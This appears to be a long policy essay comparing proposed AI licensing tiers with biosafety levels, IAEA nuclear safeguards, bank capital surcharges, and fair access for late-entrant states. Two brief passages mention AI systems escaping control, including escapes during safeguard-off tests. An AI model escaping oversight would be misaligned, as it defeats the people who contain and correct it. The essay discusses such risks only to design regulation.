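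Some laboratory accidents happened because a sample contained a virus that its handlers didn't know was there. In 2003 a person in Singapore was infected with SARS after a West Nile virus sample was contaminated with the SARS virus. In 2014 a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one and sent the culture to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. Ranking pathogens by risk doesn't protect people who don't know which one they are handling. An AI developer that believes its model is harmless is in much the same position, except that it has no equivalent of a genetic test to check.

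Laboratories have also created a tier that the rules don't define. King's College London found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL3+", meaning level 3 with extra precautions. Some use BSL3+ for experiments that make viruses more transmissible. There is no international guidance on what the extra precautions should be, and little or no research on whether they are adequate. If AI tiers leave a wide gap between two sets of duties, companies will probably also invent their own label for something in between.

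### Nuclear material

Nuclear regulation separates safety licensing from checks against weapons use, two jobs that AI proposals often combine. A national regulator decides whether a power plant is safe to run and licenses it. IAEA inspectors work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. They check whether the state is diverting nuclear material to weapons, so a plant could pass their inspections and still be unsafe.

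The rules also grade nuclear material separately for the risk of theft and the risk of diversion by the state itself. The IAEA recommends three categories of protection against theft. It uses the "significant quantity" for diversion, which is roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. The table gives the main figures for material that hasn't been in a reactor. Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the uranium masses count only that isotope.

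| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g | More than 15 g | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg | More than 15 g | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg | 75 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more | 75 kg |

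Stored Category III material needs controlled access, while Category I material needs a hardened inner area, guards around the clock and constant surveillance of anyone inside. Each state decides how to provide this protection. The categories began as recommendations, but a treaty on physical protection makes the same thresholds binding on the states that have joined it.

The strictest protection against theft starts at 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity, since a thief could strike more than once or combine material from several places. American rules deal with combinations directly. They calculate

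M = U + 2.5P

where U is the mass of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and P is the mass of plutonium. (Uranium-233, a rarer material, counts the same as plutonium.) If M is 5 kg or more, the whole stock needs the highest protection. A laboratory with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium has two Category II stocks, but M is 5.5 kg, so it can't stay in the lower category by describing them separately. The EU's aggregation rule for AI models, described earlier, prevents a similar trick.

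The IAEA also aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. AI regulators have no comparable figure for how long it takes to turn a stolen model into a working weapon.

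Even a threshold based on physics can be disputed. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity, because the 8 kg includes an allowance for losses in manufacturing. Large amounts of plutonium are also hard to account for. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

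### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was building equipment to enrich uranium at sites it hadn't declared. It also did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors didn't enter. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the war, when the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers.

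Iraq's secret programme fell outside all of the thresholds because they applied only to declared material, and setting them lower would not have caught it. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol to address this. A state that accepts it must report on the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to the manufacture of sensitive equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a state hiding nuclear work can decline it.

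Small quantities protocols exempt states with very little nuclear material from most routine safeguards. To qualify, a state must stay under limits such as 1 kg of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium and have no material in a nuclear facility. The exemption is sensible for a country with a few hospital sources, but the original version also excused states from the initial report and the inspections that would have shown whether they qualified. The IAEA tightened the standard text in 2005, but states with the old version had to agree to the change. Saudi Arabia still had the old version while building its first research reactor, and announced only in 2023 that it would give it up.

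An AI treaty could reasonably exempt states with few advanced chips from most inspections. Those states should still have to declare their chips and accept occasional checks. The treaty should also count computing power that a state rents abroad, which has no close nuclear equivalent.

Safeguards account well for declared material, and the Additional Protocol makes secret work more likely to be discovered, but they can't make a government stop. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors in 2002, then extracted plutonium from fuel the agency had been monitoring, even though the inspectors had done their job and everyone knew what was happening.

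### How regulators score a bank

Stauffacher's model for AI is the set of shared rules for banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. He considers these rules a closer match than civil aviation because they leave most other banking regulation to individual countries.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, designs the method for scoring banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created in 2009, publishes the list of banks each November after consulting national authorities. Five categories each make up 20% of the score: size, interconnectedness with other financial firms, substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments), complexity and cross-border activity. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) counts 13 indicators across these categories.

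For each indicator, the bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of large banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

If a bank has exposures of €2.4 trillion and the sample total is €80 trillion, it scores 300 for size. Suppose it also scores 290 for interconnectedness, 280 for complexity, 290 for cross-border activity and 620 for substitutability. The Basel rules cap substitutability at 500, so the overall score is

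(300 + 290 + 280 + 290 + 500) ÷ 5 = 332

The score puts the bank in a bucket that sets its surcharge, which is extra capital, mostly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. The last column of the table is based on the 2026 list as reported by the Hungarian financial site Portfolio in *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

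| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The example bank is in bucket 3, so if it has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €20 billion of extra capital. Banks on the list must also hold debt that authorities can write off or convert into shares in a crisis, and prepare plans for their own failure. Portfolio explains that regulators keep the fifth bucket empty to discourage banks from growing into it. This makes growth more expensive, whereas a compute cap would forbid it.

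### Shrinking for the score

The example bank is only three points above bucket 2, where it would need €5 billion less capital. It can easily lower its average score by three points. It could do so by cutting its complexity score by 15 points, which would require a 45-point cut if it changed only one of the three indicators that make up complexity. One of these indicators is the face value of the bank's privately traded derivatives. If the sample total is €600 trillion, the bank can cut this indicator by 45 points by cancelling €2.7 trillion of contracts. Many of these contracts offset one another, so the bank could cancel them without becoming much safer.

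Banks respond to these incentives. Researchers at the European Central Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, among others, have found that large banks reduce some of the scored activities at the end of the year, when regulators take most of the measurements, and increase them again afterwards. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. The US Federal Reserve had also suggested in 2023 that the American surcharge rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.5, so that banks would gain less from slightly lowering their scores. Averages would be hard to apply to a single training run, but an AI authority could use them for a developer's spending or its use of a data centre. The authority couldn't use small steps for permission, because it must either approve a training run or refuse it.

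National regulators also diverge. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharge for American banks (Gandel 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). It calculates a second score that replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term borrowing, then applies the higher of the two surcharges. In 2025 this gave JPMorgan a surcharge of 4.5%, compared with 2.5% on the global list. EU law lets authorities treat some business between banking union countries as domestic, which can lower a bank's surcharge. A state might weaken the system by changing the calculation to get below the common minimum, but not by going above it.

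The surcharges have made large banks hold more capital, but two bank collapses in 2023 showed the limits of the tiers. Switzerland's regulator said on 15 March that Credit Suisse, which was on the list, met its capital and liquidity requirements. Customers were withdrawing their money anyway, and four days later UBS agreed to buy the bank with government support. Silicon Valley Bank failed in California the same month. It was far too small for the global list, and its assets of about $209 billion were below the $250 billion at which the strictest American rules for large banks generally began. Regulators nevertheless guaranteed all its deposits because they judged that its failure threatened the financial system. An AI developer below the top tier could similarly cause the kind of disaster that the top tier is meant to prevent.

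### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IAEA can keep the same thresholds for so long because a kilogram of plutonium stays about as dangerous from one decade to the next, and better software doesn't make it more dangerous. By the estimate used earlier, the compute needed for a given level of AI capability halves every nine months. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate, the 8 kg threshold would have to drop to 500 g within three years. A model's danger can also change whenever a user connects it to new tools.

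Pathogens are an intermediate case. A virus in a freezer hardly changes, but GAO points out that seemingly low-risk organisms can evolve and that researchers can modify them. The definition of Risk Group 4 also includes the usual lack of a treatment, so a good new vaccine could justify moving a virus to a lower group. A model's cyber tier might likewise fall once software companies had fixed the kinds of flaws it could exploit, but it would be unwise to rely on this because some users never install the patches.

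Model theft is harder to detect than plutonium theft because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Inspectors can find missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but an inventory would not reveal that weights had been copied. Pathogens are closer to models in this respect, since a thief can grow a large culture from a tiny sample. That is one reason biosecurity programmes vet the people with access as well as counting vials.

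Bank regulators recalculate the scores every year because their measurements go out of date, but they are slow to act on the results. The 2026 list uses data from the end of 2025, and the French bank BNP Paribas, which moved up to bucket 3, has until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement. In the two years between the data and the deadline, at the same rate of progress, the compute needed to train a model of given ability would fall to less than a sixth of its starting level.

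The scores are also relative. If every bank in the sample doubled all its activities, each would keep the same share and none would move up. A relative score is useful for finding the few institutions that matter most, but it doesn't show whether the whole industry has become too dangerous. An AI scheme that ranked developers only against one another would have the same limitation, because it would always have a top tier, however safe or dangerous the models in it were.

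Governments can usually repair a bank failure, which is the largest difference between banking and frontier AI. They can guarantee deposits, sell the bank to a rival or make its investors take the losses. The Credit Suisse rescue was expensive and unpopular, but the bank's customers could still use their accounts the following Monday. Extra capital makes sense as the main duty for banks because the first damage from a failure is financial. Capital reserves would not undo the release of an engineered virus or restore control over an escaped AI system, so higher tiers have to rely on preventing such harms.

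### What is worth copying

AI licensing should follow biosafety in assessing the hazard of a pathogen separately from the risk of the work done with it. Growing a virus, for example, needs more containment than testing for it. An authority could similarly rate a model by what it can do, then set the containment for each activity. Suppose the example company's model completes the simulated attack on a corporate network. Reading its answers to written questions might need only ordinary security, but letting it attack test systems with its safeguards off would need the strictest isolation, even for an hour. Several of the 2026 escapes happened during tests of this kind.

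An AI licensing system should keep one feature of nuclear safeguards, the right to look for what a state hasn't declared. Inspectors would need access to data centres missing from the official list, to chip sales records and to staff who might know about a secret training run. AI training leaves no radioactive traces, so they would depend more on electricity use, chip registers and informants. Accepting this right should be a condition of joining, because the IAEA had to add it later as an option, and some of the states that most worried their neighbours did not accept it.

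AI licensing could borrow banking's practice of recalculating every tier on a fixed date by a published method. The Basel Committee (2025) releases the sample totals and the indicators for individual banks, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. AI developers would object to publishing their compute and test results, but they could give them to the authority in confidence. Yearly recalculation would be too slow. Quarterly would be better, with new duties starting within weeks and an immediate review after any large jump in capability. Routine recalculation would also let a regulator re-examine a company without accusing it of anything.

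If negotiators could get only one of the three into a treaty, it should be the right to look for undeclared work. An authority can't choose suitable containment for a model, or recalculate the model's tier every quarter, if it doesn't know the model exists.

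## Whether licensing would entrench today's leading companies

Every duty that AI licensing might borrow from biosafety, nuclear safeguards or banking costs money, and a large company can pay more easily than a small one. Critics therefore expect licensing to shield the companies already at the frontier from newcomers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Compliance has large fixed costs, which weigh most on small developers.
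2. Incumbents help write the standards, so the standards suit them.
3. Licences are scarce, so they are valuable to hold and worth denying to others.
4. Fewer companies therefore enter the market.

None of this requires bad faith. An executive who wants licences purely for safety could still end up with fewer competitors.

### Altman's request for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that could issue and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and led the field, so open-source developers were suspicious. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models to a licence to write code, and warned that licensing would concentrate power in a few hands. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later accused the heads of the leading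 laboratories of seeking regulatory capture. But OpenAI's leaders had written in May 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

Altman's position then shifted. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. In June 2026 OpenAI again proposed compulsory federal evaluation, but without a power to block a release. A month later Altman called for a US-led forum that would certify companies. OpenAI had more rivals by 2025, so if it had wanted licences mainly to keep rivals out, it would have had more reason to want them then. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, although the company may just have decided that a licence would slow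 it down too.

### What compliance costs a small developer

Suppose a licence costs a developer $20 million for security, tests, audits and a safety case, whatever the size of its training run. That is 2% of the cost of a $1 billion run and 20% of the cost of a $100 million run. If the smaller run falls in a registration tier whose requirements cost $1 million, the figure drops to 1%, half that for the larger run.

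The lower tier shifts the problem to developers crossing the threshold. If a developer went from a $100 million run to a $200 million run above the threshold, its compliance bill would rise from $1 million to $20 million, or 10% of the cost of the new run. The Brookings Institution's *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* reports a similar worry about a "regulatory cliff" at California's thresholds. Phasing in the duties over a developer's first two licensed runs would make the increase more gradual but leave the first run with weaker protection.

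There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of what a frontier training licence would cost. The nearest figures come from other fields. Times of San Diego puts the cost of getting a medical device through FDA approval at $75 million for Class III devices, the highest-risk class, and $24 million for Class II.

| Compliance cost | Share of a $1 billion run | Share of a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
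| Registration, $1 million (assumed) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Licence, $20 million (assumed) | 2% | 20% |
| Class II device, $24 million | 2.4% | 24% |
| Class III device, $75 million | 7.5% | 75% |

The device figures are a rough guide to AI licensing, because a device can stay on sale for years after one approval, while an AI developer may need a new licence for every training run.

AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* collects estimates for AI-related rules, including a first-year total of $89 million to $354 million for California's risk assessments across all the businesses covered. The assessments are mostly office work, priced at a blended $56.40 an hour, so these figures are of limited use for estimating the cost of guarding weights against a foreign state. But it also quotes an official estimate that assessments in later years cost 15–30% as much as in the first. If the same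 were true of licences, an established company with its systems in place would pay $3 million to $6 million a year, or at most 0.6% of the cost of its $1 billion run, while a newcomer would pay the full 20%.

Waiting for a review also costs a newcomer more, because a start-up without a product can't use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, as an incumbent can. At the earlier rate of $480,000 a day, leaving ten thousand chips idle through a six-week review costs about $20 million, as much as the assumed compliance bill.

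The claim about fixed costs therefore holds for any tier that newcomers must enter, but how much it matters depends on where that tier begins.

### Who writes the standards, and whether licences are scarce

Incumbents influence the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks American state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A rule that copies what the leading companies already do adds almost nothing to their costs, but a newcomer has to build those practices from scratch.

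But the leading companies' influence could also make the rules too weak, and weak rules cost every company little to follow. The companies also disagree about what they want. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Anthropic praised California's SB 53, OpenAI and Meta saw good points without endorsing it, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, objected. OpenAI and Meta would probably have been more enthusiastic if they had expected the act to protect them.

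The claim about scarcity is the weakest of the four, because most designs for AI licensing don't cap the number of licences. Any developer that meets the standard can have one. (The main exception is a tier reserved for one international project.) New York, by contrast, capped the number of its taxi medallions, and by 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million. AI licences could still become scarce by accident if the authority can't review enough runs. If it can review 12 a year and three large companies each submit four, no other developer can get a run reviewed that year. An authority that favoured certain companies could also shut others out, even with enough examiners. The obvious precautions are to fund more examiners through fees that rise with the size of the run, and to make licences non-transferable, so that nobody can buy a small company just for its licence.

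### New banks after the 2008 crisis

The last step of the argument, that fewer new companies enter the market, is an empirical claim, and American banking seems at first to support it strongly. A new bank needs a charter, and regulators tightened the rules after the 2008 financial crisis. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) counts an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, and only four in total from 2010 to 2015.

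One model of new bank openings in about 3,100 counties uses interest rates, population, income and other local conditions, along with a variable for each change in the regulatory regime. For 2006, it predicts 136 new banks. With the weak economy and low interest rates of 2013, but without the variable for the period from 2010, it predicts 34. At least 75% of the decline would therefore have happened without any new regulation.

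Regulation's share of the decline could be more or less than the remaining 25%, because an investor can have several reasons not to open a bank, each sufficient by itself. When the model combines the healthy economy of 2006 with the marker for 2010, it predicts only nine new banks, a fall of 94%. But the marker also captures everything else that changed around then, including a new fear of risk and interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation by itself could have caused anywhere from 0 to 93% of the decline.

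Later events make their economic explanation less convincing. The economy recovered and interest rates rose above 5%, yet an average of fewer than seven banks a year opened between 2010 and 2024. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, used annual data from 1960 to 2023 and added technology and demography to the model. By their estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in information technology investment cut the number of new banks by 88 a year, compared with 57 for opening capital and 34 for pages of federal regulation. They think technology matters most because online services let established banks reach distant customers cheaply.

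Their measure of regulation is crude because it counts pages of rules for the whole economy. The results also depend on how they measure technology. When they add the use of digital banking to the model, general investment in technology no longer has a significant effect. But both regulatory measures reduce entry in their main model, and of the two, opening capital is the closer parallel to a costly licence. The banking evidence supports a real but uncertain effect on entry, probably smaller than the collapse in new charters suggests.

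### Websites and apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, put new compliance costs on firms of every size, though it isn't a licensing law. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Within a week of enforcement beginning, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15%, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the large suppliers, especially Google and Facebook.

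By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The law may have had little lasting effect, or websites may have stopped worrying because regulators issued few fines that year. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration. Even sites with no European audience cut their connections to suppliers, which makes a control group hard to find.

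These studies suggest that, apart from the effect of fixed costs, big suppliers could become entrenched because customers may prefer companies they trust to comply. A licence could weaken this preference, since a start-up could show customers the same official approval as a large one.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found much larger effects. About a third of the available apps left when the law took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2%. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and that the decline began more than a month before the law applied. Apple's store, where the same law applied, had no similar drop. This is a serious objection to the headline numbers, but it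 doesn't affect the survey that Janßen and colleagues also ran. Of the 650 German developers surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

### What happens when a regulator lowers the tier

Medical devices offer a more direct test of tiers, because the FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower risk class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares device types that moved with others that didn't, and finds that lighter approval brought more entry and more new technology, especially from smaller and less experienced firms. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* reports that moves from Class III to Class II led to 2.3 more new devices a year, from a base of 0.5, with roughly 30% of the extra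 devices coming from new entrants and the rest from established makers.

Rogers finds no increase in severe adverse events, but Fiedler describes the safety results for these moves as mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA also presumably chooses devices it already understands well. This evidence supports moving an AI capability to a lower tier once it has a long record of safe use, but not starting it there.

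Approval can also burden the leader more than its followers. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes research by Ariel Stern, who found that the first device of a new kind spends about 34% longer in approval than the next one. If AI regulators learned in the same way, today's leading companies would have to work out how to make a good safety case, and newcomers could copy it. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to go first, so approval would help them follow the leaders more than overtake them.

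### Do high training costs make licensing irrelevant?

Defenders of licensing can reply that few companies could enter the frontier anyway. According to an op-ed in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. A $20 million licence is trivial by comparison. The op-ed also argues that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. That may be true, but an industry can survive with very few newcomers. The op-ed also proposes requiring insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. This requirement could keep out far more companies than the paperwork would, because a small firm's model can do as much damage as a large firm's and so could need as much cover.

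Critics reply that training costs fall. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $62.5 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. The $20 million licence would grow from 2% of the cost of training to 32%. Licensing would then protect the incumbents when the market would otherwise have started to erode their lead.

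Whether licensing entrenches today's leading companies depends on how the compute threshold changes. If it stays fixed, or rises with the frontier as Belfield proposes, a follower that matches an existing model with less compute can fall below it and need no licence. If the authority lowers the threshold to keep covering the same capability, the follower has to pay for a licence. Lowering the threshold therefore tracks danger best, but it also protects incumbents most. The solution is to make the licence cheaper by letting followers reuse tests and safety arguments that the authority has already accepted for similar models.

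### Open-weight developers

Upper-tier licences may require the holder to monitor users, restrict access or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of these once it has published the model's weights, however much it spends. An open-weight developer could therefore meet every condition on training, containment and testing but be unable to meet the conditions on release.

A licence formally available to everyone could therefore amount to a ban on open release in the upper tier. Under such a ban, small companies that now adapt a free model for their customers would have to rent one from an incumbent, which could change the terms. Incumbents could also charge more, because open models currently limit what closed developers can charge.

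Limits on publication would affect large firms as well as small ones, though. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, published Llama. There is also a real safety reason for treating publication differently, as the earlier estimates of cybercrime damage illustrate. A fair authority would refuse Meta or OpenAI permission to publish on the same evidence it would use to refuse a start-up.

The licensing authority could reduce the harm to open developers in two ways. It could judge publication by what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, and permit it whenever the result is tolerable, without adding conditions that no open developer could meet. It could also allow staged release, in which the developer offers the model as a hosted service for, say, six months and publishes the weights if no serious misuse appears. However, six months without serious misuse of a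 hosted service would be weak evidence of how people will use the model when nobody is monitoring them. The developer would also have to pay for hosting, which some open projects can't afford.

### Remedies and their risks

Anything that helps newcomers also increases the number of companies doing dangerous work. At the 2% risk per company assumed earlier, going from five companies to ten raises the combined chance of a catastrophe from 9.6% to 18.3%. It makes sense to encourage entry in the lower licence tiers and to be much more careful about allowing it in the upper ones.

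**Exempting lower tiers** is the least burdensome remedy and the most effective. One reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give for their spending trigger is that, if set high enough, it would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure toward concentration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that neither California's act nor New York's is meant to cover small developers. However, because of cases like the virus-design firm described earlier, a brief registration duty and a power to call in particular models are safer than a complete exemption.

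**Time-limited licences.** If standing licences expire after three years, incumbents have to meet the current standard to renew them, instead of relying on an old approval. But renewals take up examiners' time, and a company whose licence is about to expire might rush a risky training run.

The UK plans to introduce provisional licences for new financial firms. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) sets out the plan, which needs an act of Parliament. A start-up that can't yet meet every condition could trade for up to 18 months. The regulator would limit the amount and type of its business and supervise it more closely than a fully authorised firm. If the start-up didn't qualify in time, it would have to wind down.

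An AI version could let a newcomer do one training run, up to a set compute limit, in an inspected data centre and with no outside users. The example company's 48-week run would fit within 18 months. But the Treasury expects to exclude products whose harms may appear only after the licence ends, such as pension advice, and a trained model's harms may also appear that late. Winding down would therefore have to cover the model's weights, as it would if a full licence were withdrawn. The newcomer should have full security and containment in place from the first day, but could have extra time to develop its management and paperwork.

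The authority should publish its standards and pass marks, because a start-up without lobbyists needs to know in advance what the authority will accept. It should keep some of the test questions secret, because developers who know the exact questions can train their models to pass.

If a newcomer spends $20 million on complying with licensing, $8 million of it on building tests, free access to an incumbent's test tools would cut that cost from 20% of a $100 million training run to 12%. Tools that draw out a model's dangerous abilities would also help criminals, so the authority should control who gets them. If every company uses the same tests, they will all miss the same faults, so the authority could require at least one independent test for each model.

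**Public compute.** Governments could give newcomers time on publicly owned chips. By the estimate given earlier, $1 billion would pay for about ten runs of 10^26 FLOP. This addresses the cost of training, which is a much higher barrier than the licence, and is the remedy most likely to create new frontier developers. Because the government would own the site, it could inspect the work and stop a run without the developer's cooperation. Public runs should need the same licence as private ones.

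A competition authority could check each new standard for costs that don't improve safety, publish how often newcomers and incumbents are refused licences, and examine mergers between licence holders. Pressure to approve more newcomers could lead the licensing authority to accept weak safety cases. The competition authority should therefore be able to propose a cheaper way to meet a standard, but not to overturn a refusal.

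## Fair access for states that enter late

Licensing could shut out countries as well as companies. A late-entrant state is one that has no frontier developer when the scheme begins but may want one later. Nearly every country outside the United States and China is in or close to this position. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Many late entrants would therefore be joining a scheme that others had designed.

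A state that enters late can ask to use advanced models, to receive a share of the benefits, or to develop its own models. Meeting one of these requests can leave the other two unmet. Kenya's hospitals could rent an American model, but the profits would go abroad and the supplier's government could end the service, as the order of June 2026 showed. If a joint project paid Kenya $200 million a year but kept its best model for its founders, Kenya would receive money but could not use that model. A legal right to apply for a training licence is of little use to a country without chips, engineers or reliable electricity.

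Stauffacher distinguishes three meanings of "sovereign AI": control over infrastructure, the ambition to train frontier models, and the right to set national rules. He thinks control over infrastructure fits well with international cooperation, but the ambition to train frontier models is harder to reconcile with it, because competition can make a country less willing to accept outside safety limits.

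### The nuclear bargain

Stauffacher models his trade of restrictions for access on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share the technology. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

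Many states think they kept their side of this bargain and the five did not. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the negotiations must lead to disarmament, and in 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, according to an opinion article on InDepthNews. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that nine countries still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. That is far fewer than the roughly 70,000 of the mid-1980s, but some arsenals are growing again, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026.

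Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear technology but sets no amount or deadline, and Stauffacher writes that the Global South widely regards the promise as under-delivered. Supplier countries are also reluctant to share enrichment technology, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without agreement for the third time in a row, after four drafts of the final document (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*). Its president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Six months later, Khotcholava still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

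Yet the treaty has done much of what its drafters wanted. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on non-proliferation impressive, since far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Resentment has done more to stop members from tightening the rules than to make them leave. Brazil, for example, has declined the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol and complains that the nuclear powers have been slow to disarm.

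An AI treaty would probably cause more resentment than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because it would require a larger sacrifice. Most NPT members gave up a weapon they didn't want and kept the right to build power stations. The same frontier AI model that could help an attacker may also design medicines and write software, so a country that gives up developing such models also gives up an industry.

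Early access is easier to provide for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor can take a decade to build, but a licensed company could open its model to a new member on the day the treaty took effect. Stauffacher says access must be "real, funded, and early", and governments could meet all three conditions, at least for the use of models.

### When the United States ranked countries

The United States has already tried sorting countries into tiers. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set how many advanced chips countries in each tier could import. The table follows CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, with limits in units of Nvidia's H100 chip.

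| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including the UK, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Poland, Israel and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of refusal |

The cap had large exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and didn't count towards it, and a Tier 2 government could double its cap by aligning its policies with those of the United States. A company that met strict security rules could have its own allowance, rising to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that these chips wouldn't count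 against the host country's cap either.

According to CSIS, the aim was to keep Tier 2 at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP. The cap alone couldn't do that, because a country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could finish a run of that size in 58 days, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% of peak speed. But the cap was fixed in processing power, so it allowed only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. As the leading clusters kept growing, it would have held Tier 2 further back each year.

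Middle-tier governments objected to their ranking as much as to the limits. Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, and a deputy minister said the limit wouldn't slow Polish AI for the next two years but would be a problem in the long term (Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025)). President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland was in "the second basket" (translated by Small Wars Journal (2025)). The rule put ten EU members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports fears that the rule would derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

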